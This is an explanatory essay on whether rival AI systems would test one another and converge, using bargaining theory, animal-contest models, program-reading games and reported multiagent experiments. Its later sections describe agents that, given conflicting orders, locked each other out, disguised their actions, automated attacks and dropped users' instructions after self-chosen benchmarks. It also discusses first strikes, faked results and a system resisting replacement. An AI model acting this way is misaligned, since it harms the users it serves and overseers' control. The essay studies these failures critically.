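# Would strong AI systems test one another and converge on the best approach?

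## What would it mean for AI systems to test each other and settle on the best?

Convergence through mutual testing is the prediction that, in a world with many capable AI systems, the systems will compare themselves with their rivals, worse performers will give way to better ones, and many systems will eventually follow one approach. It concerns agents, which are AI systems that take many steps towards a goal, such as repairing a program or scheduling freight. Most agents today combine a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, with software that lets the model's output operate other tools.

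Agents already compare approaches in a small way. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, described products that run several copies of one model in parallel. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Research, outscored a single copy of the model Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on the company's internal test of research tasks, partly because it used nearly four times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Epoch AI expected agents to try different approaches and tell each other which look promising. This is the easy case, because copies of one model working for one customer have little reason to conflict. Agents from different laboratories may have competing interests, and Epoch AI thought their future was much harder to predict.

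In the bolder version, rival systems do the same. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI* imagined a hundred AGIs (artificial general intelligences, able to do most of what people can) controlled by governments, companies and rich individuals. They would know nearly everything about each other, so they would mostly avoid war, because both sides would know who would win and "the weaker AGI just defers in advance". Systems might also converge without ever interacting. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) conjectured that systems which keep rewriting themselves to become more intelligent will all end with the same software architecture, wherever they started.

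### The argument in five steps

Suppose that three AI systems run a region's power grid, one in the north, one on the coast and one in the inland towns. Each forecasts tomorrow's demand and decides how much reserve generation to keep ready. All three want fewer blackouts, and each has its own forecasting method. They could run all three methods on last winter's records, count the evenings on which each would have left the grid short, and adopt the method with the fewest. For this to work in general, five things have to hold:

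1. The systems can test one another.
2. They read the result correctly.
3. The loser gives way.
4. "Best" means the same to all of them.
5. So fewer different outcomes remain.

"Best" can mean different things here. The coastal system might be the strongest because it controls most of the power stations. The northern system might have the best approach because its forecasts are the most accurate. The inland system might have the best values because it aims at what the region's residents actually want. One system won't necessarily have all three qualities, and testing for one gives little evidence about the others.

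The first step is easy on the grid, where everyone can read the blackout records, but harder between rivals with something to hide. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligent AI, suggests that AIs might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty. The LessWrong post *Freeing Thucydides* is more cautious. It points out that reading a model's weights, the numbers set during training, does not by itself show how the model will behave, and that each method of checking must itself be checked. The step fails if systems can hide their abilities or fake a result while a rival watches, or if the only reliable test is an actual fight.

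Judging which system did better on a test can be hard. Yampolskiy asked how anyone should rank two programs when one plays better chess and the other better poker, since every change to a program improves it in one area and worsens it in another. He added that a system judging a more intelligent successor would have to test for intelligence above its own level, which he regarded as an unsolved problem. That problem is small when outcomes are easy to count, since even a system that forecasts blackouts poorly can count them, and large when the losing system has to follow the winner's reasoning. Experiments can test whether agents recognize the better answer by giving one member of a group the right answer and seeing whether the group follows that member or a more confident one who is wrong.

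As for whether the loser would give way, another participant in the LessWrong thread doubted that a hundred-way balance of power would last more than a few years, because weapons seem to favour attack and self-improving systems could keep inventing new ones. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, argue that capable AGIs might still end up in conflicts that every party likes less than some other available outcome. Bargaining theory, which studies why rivals fight when a deal would leave them all better off, is relevant to when this happens. Observing agents with conflicting orders would be a more direct check. If they overwrite each other's work or lock each other out when they could have yielded, the third step, in which the loser gives way, fails for agents of that kind.

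At the fourth step, the two grid systems can disagree even when they agree on the facts. Suppose the northern system prioritizes reliability and the coastal system prioritizes low prices. Both agree that there is a 2% chance of a blackout tomorrow evening and that extra reserve would remove the risk for $400,000. Buying the reserve makes sense if avoiding a blackout is worth more than $400,000 ÷ 0.02, or $20 million. The northern system values avoiding a blackout at $50 million, so it buys the reserve. The coastal system values it at $5 million, so it doesn't. A trial could show that the 2% should have been 3%, but it couldn't show that the $50 million should have been $5 million, because that figure isn't a forecast.

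The philosopher Nick Bostrom denies that more intelligent systems must come to agree on such things anyway, though Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, noted that people commonly assume they would. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) sets out the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a system can use that skill for any end, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, though Bostrom does not rest it on Hume. He argues that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, a system might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

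The thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which ones companies will build. Bostrom also allows exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal. *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) defends a narrower version. In that version, superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with a very broad range of goals. The same goes for any superintelligence they build directly or indirectly. If training in practice pushed all capable systems towards the same values, the fourth step could hold and the thesis would still be true.

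There is another reason to expect tests to change methods but not values. An agent that wants reliable power will get less of it if its future self wants something else, so it has reason to protect its final goal. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and explicitly excludes subgoals, which an intelligent agent revises whenever it learns something. The northern system should therefore accept a better forecast but resist a new aim, since both responses serve its current goal. Bostrom lists exceptions here too. For example, an agent might rewrite its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

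*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that better reasoners will think more and more alike, since there is one reality to predict and, for a given situation and a given goal, one action most likely to succeed. This argument does not imply that their goals will also converge, and the AIs in the post reason almost identically but still have different goals.

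### Four ways to end up alike

Suppose that a year later all three districts follow a single rule for buying reserve power. Several quite different histories could lie behind that.

The coastal and inland systems may have looked at the record, judged the northern system more likely to be right, and adopted its rule. This is deference, which changes a system's judgements about facts and methods but not its aims.

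Alternatively, the coastal system may still want low prices and think the reserves are a waste, but stop objecting because the northern system controls most of the power stations and would win any struggle over them. This is concession, which is also what the LessWrong commenter described, despite using the word "defers". If a weaker AGI backs down because it would lose a war, that shows its rival is stronger but is no evidence that its rival is right.

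Selection doesn't require any system to change its mind. The grid's owners shut down two of the systems and install copies of the third. They lose anything the two did better, such as forecasting in storms, and they copy all of the third's habits, whether or not those habits helped it win. Much depends on how the owners choose. If they keep the system with the lowest running costs, a system that spends money on maintenance may lose to one that doesn't. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, worries about a larger version of this problem, in which an AI that devotes some of its effort to helping people expands more slowly than one that devotes none.

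The last possibility is a merger, in which the northern and coastal systems hand control to a single successor that values both reliability and price, in agreed proportions. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* describes a version for unequal parties, in which an agent that holds 30% of a pair's resources surrenders, and the victor rewrites itself to spend up to 30% of the total on what the loser wanted.

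These histories can look identical from outside for years, but their differences show when circumstances change. If the inland system had deferred, it will reconsider after a winter in which the northern rule fails badly. If the coastal system had conceded, it will reopen the argument about prices once it has more power stations. After selection, the losing system no longer exists to do either. After a merger, what happens depends on how firmly the successor holds to the merger's terms.

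Long-run forecasters disagree about which route will matter most. One commenter on *Freeing Thucydides* expects deals between AIs to make selection far weaker than it has been historically, and so gives less weight to futures ruined by competition. This depends on the deals being enforceable. The post itself adds that a settlement serves whoever holds power when the parties agree to it.

### One system or many, one future or several

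Discussions of convergence often turn into discussions of a single ruler, usually called a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A superintelligent machine or a democratic world republic could be a singleton. Beren calls the expectation of a single controlling AI "monotheism" and contrasts it with "polytheism", a long-lasting world of many AIs with roughly equal power. The outcome depends partly on how fast AIs can improve themselves. Beren argues that a leader can pull away permanently only if it can double its abilities through self-improvement in much less time than its lead over the next competitor. If training a successor takes three to six months, a lead of a few months allows one or two rounds of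 improvement, and Beren leans slightly towards thinking that no leader will pull away permanently.

Yampolskiy thought that convergence on one architecture would imply a singleton, but that requires a further premise about values, since three copies of one forecasting program can serve three owners who want different things. He also said that convergence would happen only if intelligence has an upper limit and all the systems reach it, then trim their code to the shortest program that attains it. If there is no limit, if several equally short programs attain it, or if the systems specialise in different environments, they may stay different. Conversely, a singleton need not be uniform. Bostrom stressed that it can contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, much as a liberal state does.

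Diversity can mean how much the systems within one world differ from each other, or how much the possible futures differ from each other. A thought experiment in *The Polarity Problem* helps separate the two. Each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. Either one AGI defeats all the others, or a large population of them coexists.

If one system in ten is aligned, and an aligned system scores 1 and any other scores 0, the variance of a single draw, a standard measure of spread, is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If *n* independently drawn systems survive with equal power, the average variance within a world is 0.09 × (1 − 1/*n*), and the variance between worlds in the aligned share is 0.09/*n*. The two add up to 0.09. With one survivor, all the variance is between worlds, because one world in ten is fully aligned and the other nine are not aligned at all. With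 a hundred survivors, nearly all the variance is within each world, and about a tenth of the systems in each are aligned.

So a contest with a single winner can eliminate diversity within a world while leaving the range of possible futures as wide as it could be. People will live in only one of those futures, which is why Bostrom warned about having all the eggs in one basket. But the calculation assumes that a system's chance of winning is unrelated to its values. If the same kind of system won every time, diversity would also shrink across possible futures, as the fifth step requires if it is to cover those futures as well as a single world.

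An experiment with human listeners gives some reason to doubt that AI systems would converge on the best approach. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, had 14,341 people download songs they did not know, either with or without seeing what earlier participants had chosen. Stronger social influence concentrated success on fewer songs and made the hits harder to predict. The best songs still rarely did poorly, so quality had some effect. Listeners had little to lose from a bad song, however, and AI systems might look harder before copying each other when more is at stake, as when a bad forecast can black out a city.

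A more thorough search may not find the best approach if approaches improve with use. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that get better as more people adopt them, and finds that chance events can lock an economy into one that is not necessarily the most efficient. Similarly, a forecasting method that wins the first trial on the grid will collect the most data from then on, so it may well perform best in every later trial. The winner of that first trial could depend on where the first winter storm lands.

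## Why would rival AI systems measure strength instead of fighting?

Fighting is wasteful, so two rivals who could both predict the result would do better to settle without fighting. Political scientists developed this idea to explain war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight when both sides suffer losses whoever wins. His answer applies to any two parties that want the same thing and can estimate their chances, so it also helps show when AI systems could replace a fight with a test of strength.

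### The bargaining range

Suppose the coastal and northern grid systems are competing for a large new battery, whose capacity they can split in any proportion. If they fight over it by attacking each other's software and cutting each other's lines, the coastal system has a 0.7 chance of winning the whole battery. Each system also loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the battery in the fight, through damage and delay.

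The coastal system can then expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the battery's value from fighting. The northern system can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so it prefers any deal that leaves it more than 0.2 and gives the coastal system less than 0.8. Any split that gives the coastal system between 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore better for both than a fight.

Let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the losses that fighting would cause A and B, whoever wins, as fractions of the prize. A prefers a share *x* to fighting if *x* > *p* − *a*. B prefers the remainder if 1 − *x* > 1 − *p* − *b*, or *x* < *p* + *b*. Both therefore prefer a deal to fighting when *x* is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, an interval that Fearon calls the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, so some deal is always possible if fighting causes any loss. When A is almost certain to win, *p* + *b* exceeds 1, and B would rather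 hand over the whole prize than fight. The LessWrong commenter had this case in mind when predicting that weaker AGIs would back down in advance.

The result assumes that the parties can divide the prize and don't enjoy gambling. Both assumptions are less restrictive than they look. If the prize were a single control room, the systems could hold a lottery that gave the coastal system a 70% chance of getting it. Each system would have the same odds as in a fight, without the damage, so the lottery would suit even a system that liked gambling. Fearon notes that Mafia families apparently avoided internal wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the draw.

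Now suppose the northern system wrongly puts the coastal system's chance of winning at 0.4. It expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, so it will offer the coastal system at most 0.5. The coastal system won't take less than 0.6, so they fight. If a test raised the northern system's estimate of the coastal system's chance to 0.5, both would accept one split, with 0.6 going to the coastal system and 0.4 to the northern system. If the test raised the estimate further, both would accept a range of splits.

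The test doesn't have to be perfect. The northern system can underestimate its rival by up to 0.2, the two systems' combined losses from fighting, before the range disappears. The less the systems would lose by fighting, the more accurate the test has to be. If each system's loss were only 0.01 of the battery, their estimates would have to agree to within 0.02. Losses could be this small in a conflict between programs if it destroyed little that either side valued.

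### Why they can't just tell each other

Fearon concludes that when two fully rational parties disagree about who would win a fight, at least one of them must know something that the other doesn't, because with the same information they should reach the same estimate. Less capable reasoners could also disagree because they analyse the same facts differently. The two rational parties would both gain from pooling what they know, because that would reveal the deals they prefer to fighting.

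But each system also wants a larger share. If the northern system could get a better split by announcing that it was strong, it would do so even if it was weak, so the coastal system would learn nothing from the announcement. Fearon proves this for announcements that a party can make without giving anything up. A signal is believable only if a weaker party would be unwilling to send it, as with an expensive mobilization, and such signals can themselves bring war closer.

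In early 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it merely said that its army was stronger, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have stopped working.

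Rivals who agree about their relative strength may still fight. In Fearon's model, one side can know the odds exactly but not know how much its opponent minds the losses from fighting. It then does best to demand more than a determined opponent would accept, and so to run some risk of war. A contest that measured only who would win would not show how much each side minds those losses, which the bargainers also need to know.

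### How animals compare themselves

Many animals face the same problem and settle it without serious injury. In 1974 the biologist Geoffrey Parker proposed that they judge each other's resource-holding power, the ability to win a fight over food, territory or a mate, before they escalate. A weaker animal that leaves early loses the resource but avoids being hurt in a fight it would probably lose.

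Field evidence for this comes from male dung flies, which struggle over females. *Dung fly struggles* reports that an attacking male gives up sooner the larger the female's current owner is relative to him. Struggles between two small males lasted about as long as struggles between two large ones, and both differed from struggles between a large male and a small one. The flies therefore seem to respond to their relative size. If small males simply tired sooner, struggles between two of them should have been the shortest.

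Size can mislead, because an animal can raise its fur to look bigger and its condition may have changed. The biologists Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar therefore modelled a contest as repeated sampling, which they called the sequential assessment game. Each display or shove gives both animals a noisy reading of their relative strength. Their estimates improve as the readings add up, and an animal leaves once its estimate of its own relative strength falls low enough. According to the University of Maryland's *Sequential assessment*, the model predicts that fights last longer and do more harm when the animals are closely matched, and that they also last longer when the resource is more valuable. *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981) adds that natural selection favours short contests when each round reveals a lot about fighting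 ability.

Some animals do fight to the death. *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990) adds the possibility of death to the sequential assessment game, and finds that whether animals fight to the death depends largely on how the value of the resource compares with the value of the animal's future. An animal that can expect little from the rest of its life has little reason to give up a fight. An AI system whose owners are about to replace it might be in a similar position, if it cared about something its replacement would not pursue.

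### Learning from a limited fight

Wars can work like these contests. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, models a war in which two sides exchange offers between battles and one side doesn't know how strong the other is. A weak side can bluff in negotiations but not in battle, so its results gradually reveal its weakness. The war ends once the two sides agree closely enough on the odds that further fighting would teach them too little to be worth the losses. This usually happens well before either side is beaten.

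A single battle can greatly change a side's beliefs about its opponent's strength. In one numerical example, a side thinks there is a 10% chance that its opponent is strong and a 90% chance that its opponent is moderately strong. It would win only 15% of battles against a strong opponent, but 75% against a moderately strong one. Winning the first battle lowers its estimate of the chance that the opponent is strong from 10% to about 2%, while losing raises it to about 27%.

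Slantchev finds that offers and refusals reveal more than battles do, because a strong side will refuse terms that a weaker one would accept. His original proof of how quickly offers reveal strength was wrong. Slantchev (2006) corrects it in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations: A Correction* and maintains that the main conclusions stand. In the corrected version, patient opponents of every strength may make demands that they know the other side will reject, so their offers reveal nothing for a while. This exception may matter for AI systems, which could be very patient.

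A test can also make a fight more likely. In *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015), one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing its own chance of winning, and at first it regards every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The other side knows the true chance. If fighting costs each side 0.1 of the prize, the first side's best demand under that initial belief is 0.9 of the prize, which the other side will refuse 80% of the time.

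Suppose the two sides fight one skirmish before the demand, and the uninformed side wins it with the same probability as it would win the war. If it loses the skirmish, it cuts its demand to 0.7, but its opponent is now probably strong, so the risk of war still rises to 84%. If it wins, the risk falls to about 67%. The two results are equally likely beforehand, so the skirmish reduces the average risk only from 80% to about 76%. Fey shows that enough information eventually eliminates the risk, but a few noisy tests may reduce it only slightly.

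### What changes for software

Unlike animals and armies, programs can rerun a fight. The two grid systems could have copies of themselves fight over the battery a thousand times in a sealed simulation. If the coastal copy won 700 of the fights, the sampling error would be about three percentage points either way, and the battery deal can tolerate an error of twenty points. Most of the remaining doubt would be about whether the simulation resembled a real fight and whether each system had used its best attacks or held them back.

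Programs can also read each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz applied this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. In his version, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither player gains by switching to a different one, because the other player's program would then betray them. But the programs would also betray each other over a harmless difference in their code.

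Caspar Oesterheld's later design is more forgiving. The program cooperates unconditionally with some small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and does whatever the opponent would do against it. Without that small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

Unlike these programs, rivals measuring their strength usually have something to hide. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) describe two countries close to war over territory. The first country doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second country also has a weak point, which could be in either of two places. The first country would gain by attacking the right place but would lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it attacks neither as long as it has to guess.

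The second country could invite inspectors to see its army, but they would also discover the weak point. Even if its army is strong, and proving this would get it a better offer, it is better off keeping the inspectors out. The first country thinks a weak army is more likely, so it makes an offer that only a weak opponent would accept, and the strong country fights. The refusal to allow inspections doesn't show that the second country is weak, because a strong country also has a good reason to refuse. In other situations, a refusal to disclose often reveals bad news, because anyone with good news would have shared it.

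DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each party submits a program that reveals its private information only if the other party's program will do the same and then keep to an agreed deal, which can include leaving the weak point alone. If the other program fails this check, the first reveals nothing and punishes the other party. They prove that with such programs, the parties can reach any feasible outcome, including one that wastes nothing, as long as it gives each party at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it.

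The theorem shows that such a settlement is possible and stable, but it doesn't determine which one the systems will reach. In the battery example, the coastal system wants 0.8 and the northern system wants to give it 0.6. They could both disclose everything and still fail to agree on a figure in between, and DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that parties may fail to cooperate for this reason.

### Fakes and flattering results

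A system might show its rival one program and run another. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider this a real obstacle. They suggest that each system could place a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies would report only what both sides had agreed to disclose, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything more. This protects secrets, but someone still has to verify that the copy in the box matches the system outside.

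Cryptography may help with part of this. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes how someone can commit to a set of rules without revealing them, run them later, and let everyone check that they haven't changed. A grid system could use something similar to bind itself to a hidden strategy, but this would not prove that the system had no second program running elsewhere.

Simulation has a related weakness, because a program that can detect that it is being simulated could cooperate there and betray its rival outside. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs get no information about how many layers of simulation they are in, which prevents this trick among programs built to that design. It's harder to rule out in a trained neural network, where any commitment may be spread over billions of weights. Systems from different developers might also be unable to read each other's commitments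 at all. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that no AI system or human institution had the transparency their scheme requires, and presented it as an ideal to work towards.

A system that can't fake results may still choose which ones to show. It could run twenty private trials and publish the best three. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies someone who publicly commits to one experiment but can then run others in private and disclose only some of the results. This person is less persuasive than someone who could credibly promise to run only the first experiment, provided that the audience is unsure enough about how many extra experiments there could be and the person would be tempted to hide some results. So a system with good results also has a reason to want joint tests under rules fixed in advance.

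A party can benefit from choosing which true information to disclose. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) describes a cautious player who judges each option by its worst possible result. The opponent truthfully commits to how it would respond to one of the options, which rules out the result the cautious player feared. The cautious player then switches to that option, and the opponent's payoff rises from 2 to 3.

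### When striking first pays

Everything so far assumes that the odds are the same whoever attacks. If the attacker has an advantage, a deal has to give each side enough that it won't attack first. Suppose that the coastal system would win with probability 0.85 if it struck first, but only 0.55 if the northern system struck first. The coastal system would then hold back only if it got at least 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75 of the battery. The northern system would hold back only if the coastal share were at most 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.65, so no split would satisfy both.

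In general, no peaceful split is stable when the gap between the two probabilities exceeds the systems' combined losses from fighting. Both systems would still prefer a deal, and a third party that could punish an attacker would make one possible. Better measurement doesn't help here, because the systems already agree about the odds. It could do harm if an inspection showed each system where to strike.

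A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that superintelligent systems would have this incentive to strike first. One system would disable its rival in seconds, and humans would see only an unexplained failure. The essay is speculative, and its author concedes that the attacker would have to find and destroy every backup. Hidden backups that could retaliate would reduce the advantage of striking first and make peaceful deals easier to sustain.

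Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone have caused many wars. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that these advantages narrow the range of stable deals and so make other problems worse. This is somewhat reassuring about AI systems too, but less so if they keep inventing new forms of attack, because they would then have no long record of peace with the same weapons.

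### When power is about to shift

A deal can also fail because one side will soon be stronger. Suppose the battery yields a benefit worth 1 each year, and both systems value each year's benefit at 90% of the previous year's, so all the future benefits together are worth 10. The northern system would win a fight today with probability 0.7. Next year the coastal system will finish an upgrade, and the northern system's chance will fall to 0.2. A fight reduces each side's payoff by 1, and the winner keeps the battery for good.

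If the northern system fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, it can get at most the whole benefit this year, which is worth 1. From next year on, the coastal system will leave it only as much as it could get by fighting then. That is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, or 0.9 in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the northern system attacks.

A better deal would let the northern system keep 65% of the battery permanently. The northern system would get 6.5 and the coastal system 3.5, while the coastal system can expect only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 from a fight today. But the coastal system can't credibly promise to honour that split after its upgrade. This is the commitment problem, and it arises even though both systems know the odds and each other's aims and want to avoid a fight.

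A weak AI system might refuse to take a test, because its rivals could offer it less once they knew it was weak. It might agree if it could first secure a minimum share that didn't depend on the result. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon, 2007) models a similar problem, in which a government makes offers to a rebel group of unknown strength. If the group accepts an offer, it reveals that it is weak, and the government can then reduce the offer. Weak rebels who foresee this have a reason to keep fighting.

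The rising side could remedy this by limiting its own strength. In Fearon's model, it may have an incentive to do so because this can prevent an attack. The coastal system could cancel part of its upgrade or give its rival some of the new hardware. AI systems might also be able to merge, as described earlier. Each of these works only if the other side can check what was done, and faked code could make that difficult.

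### Strength sets the terms

The bargaining range depends on the odds of winning and the losses that fighting would cause. The quality of each side's approach matters only if it helps that side fight. If the northern system forecasts demand better but would still lose seven fights in ten, its forecasts do not increase its share of the battery. After a successful test, both systems would agree that the coastal system has a 0.7 chance of winning, but they would still disagree about what the battery is for. In the terms used earlier, the northern system would have conceded without deferring.

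Good values can even weaken a system's bargaining position. Suppose the northern system cares about the households that would lose power during a fight, so it counts the damage from fighting as 0.25 instead of 0.1. The bargaining range now runs from 0.6 to 0.95, and the added settlements are all worse for the northern system. A rival that didn't care about the households could use their safety as leverage.

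A settlement also doesn't necessarily make the systems alike. If they split the battery 0.7 to 0.3, each can run its part in its own way, and both approaches survive. The theory leads to a single system in control only when one side is so much stronger that the other gives up everything. All of this assumes that the parties weigh their odds and the losses a fight would bring before they act, which today's agents may not do. Researchers have begun to check by giving agents conflicting orders in a shared codebase.

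## What do AI agents do when their orders conflict?

Bargaining theory assumes that the parties know they are rivals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agents had to discover this for themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave three copies of one model the job of migrating a backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, from Python to another programming language. One copy had orders to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript, so at most one of them could succeed.

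Each copy worked on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and the backend was on a fourth. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. They all had administrator rights on the shared machine, so each could undo the others' work or shut them out. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each episode for up to four hours. It based the setup on behaviour it had seen in real use.

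With every model, the copies soon began fighting each other. They assumed someone was deliberately obstructing their work, so they shut down each other's programs, locked each other's accounts and disguised what they were doing. Some automated these attacks so they would continue unattended.

A test of strength wouldn't have prevented this, because the agents had mistaken a competing instruction for an attack and weren't disagreeing about who would win. The setup also rewarded striking first, since an agent that locked the others out would almost certainly win, and one that waited could be locked out itself. The previous section's reasoning about first strikes implies that purely self-interested agents in that position have almost no stable peaceful deal available.

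### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. Some ended by force, with one agent locking the others out. Some ended in passivity, with all but one agent refusing to continue. Others ended in a truce, which required every agent to agree to a resolution. In the rest, the agents never settled the conflict.

Most episodes with the earliest models tested, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce.

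That figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. Anthropic counted some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 as truces even though one agent had first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic reports that Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively. It concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better, and may use force sooner.

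The reversals are also hard to explain as bargaining. An agent that has locked out its rivals has already won, so it would have no reason to let them back in if it wanted only to complete its own migration. These agents must have given weight to something else, such as their peers' work, their peers' users or the wishes of whoever was in charge.

In many of the truces, agents left written apologies in the codebase, removed their hostile programs, explained that their orders conflicted and asked for a human to intervene. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly. Anthropic suspects that these truces depend partly on whether a model considers what the other agents are trying to do. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider this and kept escalating.

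### The tournaments

In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 settled the conflict with a tournament. They compared the application's performance in each language, on the understanding that the winner would keep the codebase. In the case Anthropic describes, Rust won. The Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

Nobody had told the agents to do this. In its private reasoning, the Rust agent looked for an objective criterion that everyone could verify, and predicted that Rust would win on performance. It called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled", and noted in one passage that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". This is another example of the problem of flattering results, but here the agent chose the test rather than which results to show.

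Of the known experiments, this one comes closest to the prediction that AI systems will test one another and yield to the best. But Anthropic reports tournaments only for Mythos 5, and "several episodes" out of 120 suggests they were uncommon even with that model. Anthropic doesn't say whether the tournaments ended fights that had already started, but they probably did, since sabotage began quickly with every model.

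The tournaments also compared programming languages, and the three agents were copies of one model. Rust programs usually run faster than equivalent TypeScript programs. The Rust agent won largely because it had been ordered to use Rust, so its victory was not evidence that it was more capable or had better judgement than the other two.

Speed also may not have been what the users cared about. Suppose one user chose Go because six colleagues already know it and will have to maintain the program for years. Another might have chosen TypeScript because the rest of the company's software uses it. A speed test doesn't account for either reason. The agents agreed on a definition of "best" only by replacing their users' definitions with their own. This is a failure at the fourth of the argument's five steps, and the agents' agreement concealed it.

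*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, argues that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded, because the agents' deal dropped two of the three users' requirements without involving the users. It recommends that someone outside the negotiation decide whether a task is complete, and that the system stop and return to a human when instructions conflict. The truces in which agents asked for human help came closer to this because they left the choice of language to people, although the coordination was less impressive than in a tournament.

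### Why did the losers agree?

Differences in strength don't explain why the losing agents conceded. The three agents were copies of one model with the same rights, so each had roughly a one-in-three chance of winning a fight. Suppose Rust had a 90% chance of winning a speed test, and Go and TypeScript had 5% each. A lottery would have given the Go agent a 33% chance. If all it wanted was a backend in Go, it should have rejected the speed test and demanded a lottery.

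If it couldn't get a lottery, it should have preferred the speed test to a fight only if the fight would have done it damage worth more than 28% of the value of winning. That's possible, since one copy of Mythos Preview worried that an endless fight would make the application unusable. Avoiding that damage is a reason to accept some settlement, but it doesn't explain why the losers accepted one that favoured Rust so heavily.

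The agents that lost the speed test may have wanted the application to run well, besides following their orders. If so, the test gave them relevant evidence, and they accepted the result partly because they were deferring to that evidence. Or they may have thought that any measurable criterion was fair, without asking whom it favoured. They may also have bargained badly, in which case a more capable agent would have held out for a lottery or a different test. These explanations lead to different predictions about future systems, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

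Researchers could repeat the experiment with different incentives for the agents, for example by letting the Go agent choose the metric or making Rust slower than the alternatives. If the losers still yielded when the test plainly favoured a rival and a lottery was available, bad bargaining would be a less likely explanation.

The losing agents gave up a user's instruction, which is not the kind of final goal that Bostrom expects agents to protect. The three copies of Mythos 5 presumably had nearly the same underlying values and differed mainly in what their users had asked for. So we can't infer from their concessions whether a system would abandon something it ultimately cared about because a rival scored better. Systems from different developers might also have found it harder to trust each other's benchmarks.

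The experiment also cannot show how often such conflicts happen. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that researchers created the conflicting orders and granted the administrator rights, and that ordinary work rarely combines the two.

### Sharing a budget

Agents more often come into conflict because they need the same limited resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied several such conflicts, using models from three developers. In one, between 4 and 16 researchers each gave an agent a queue of jobs to run overnight. The shared budget was too small for all the jobs, and agents could stop or shrink each other's jobs. Each agent knew how important its own user's jobs were and could message the others to compare.

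An ideal group would run the most valuable jobs first, which would require some agents to give way. Few groups came close. Averaged over all the scenarios, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, and teams of Sonnet 5 agents achieved 12%. A single agent that served all the users achieved 64% with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5. When team members couldn't send messages, the Opus 5 teams achieved 7% and the Sonnet 5 teams achieved 2%.

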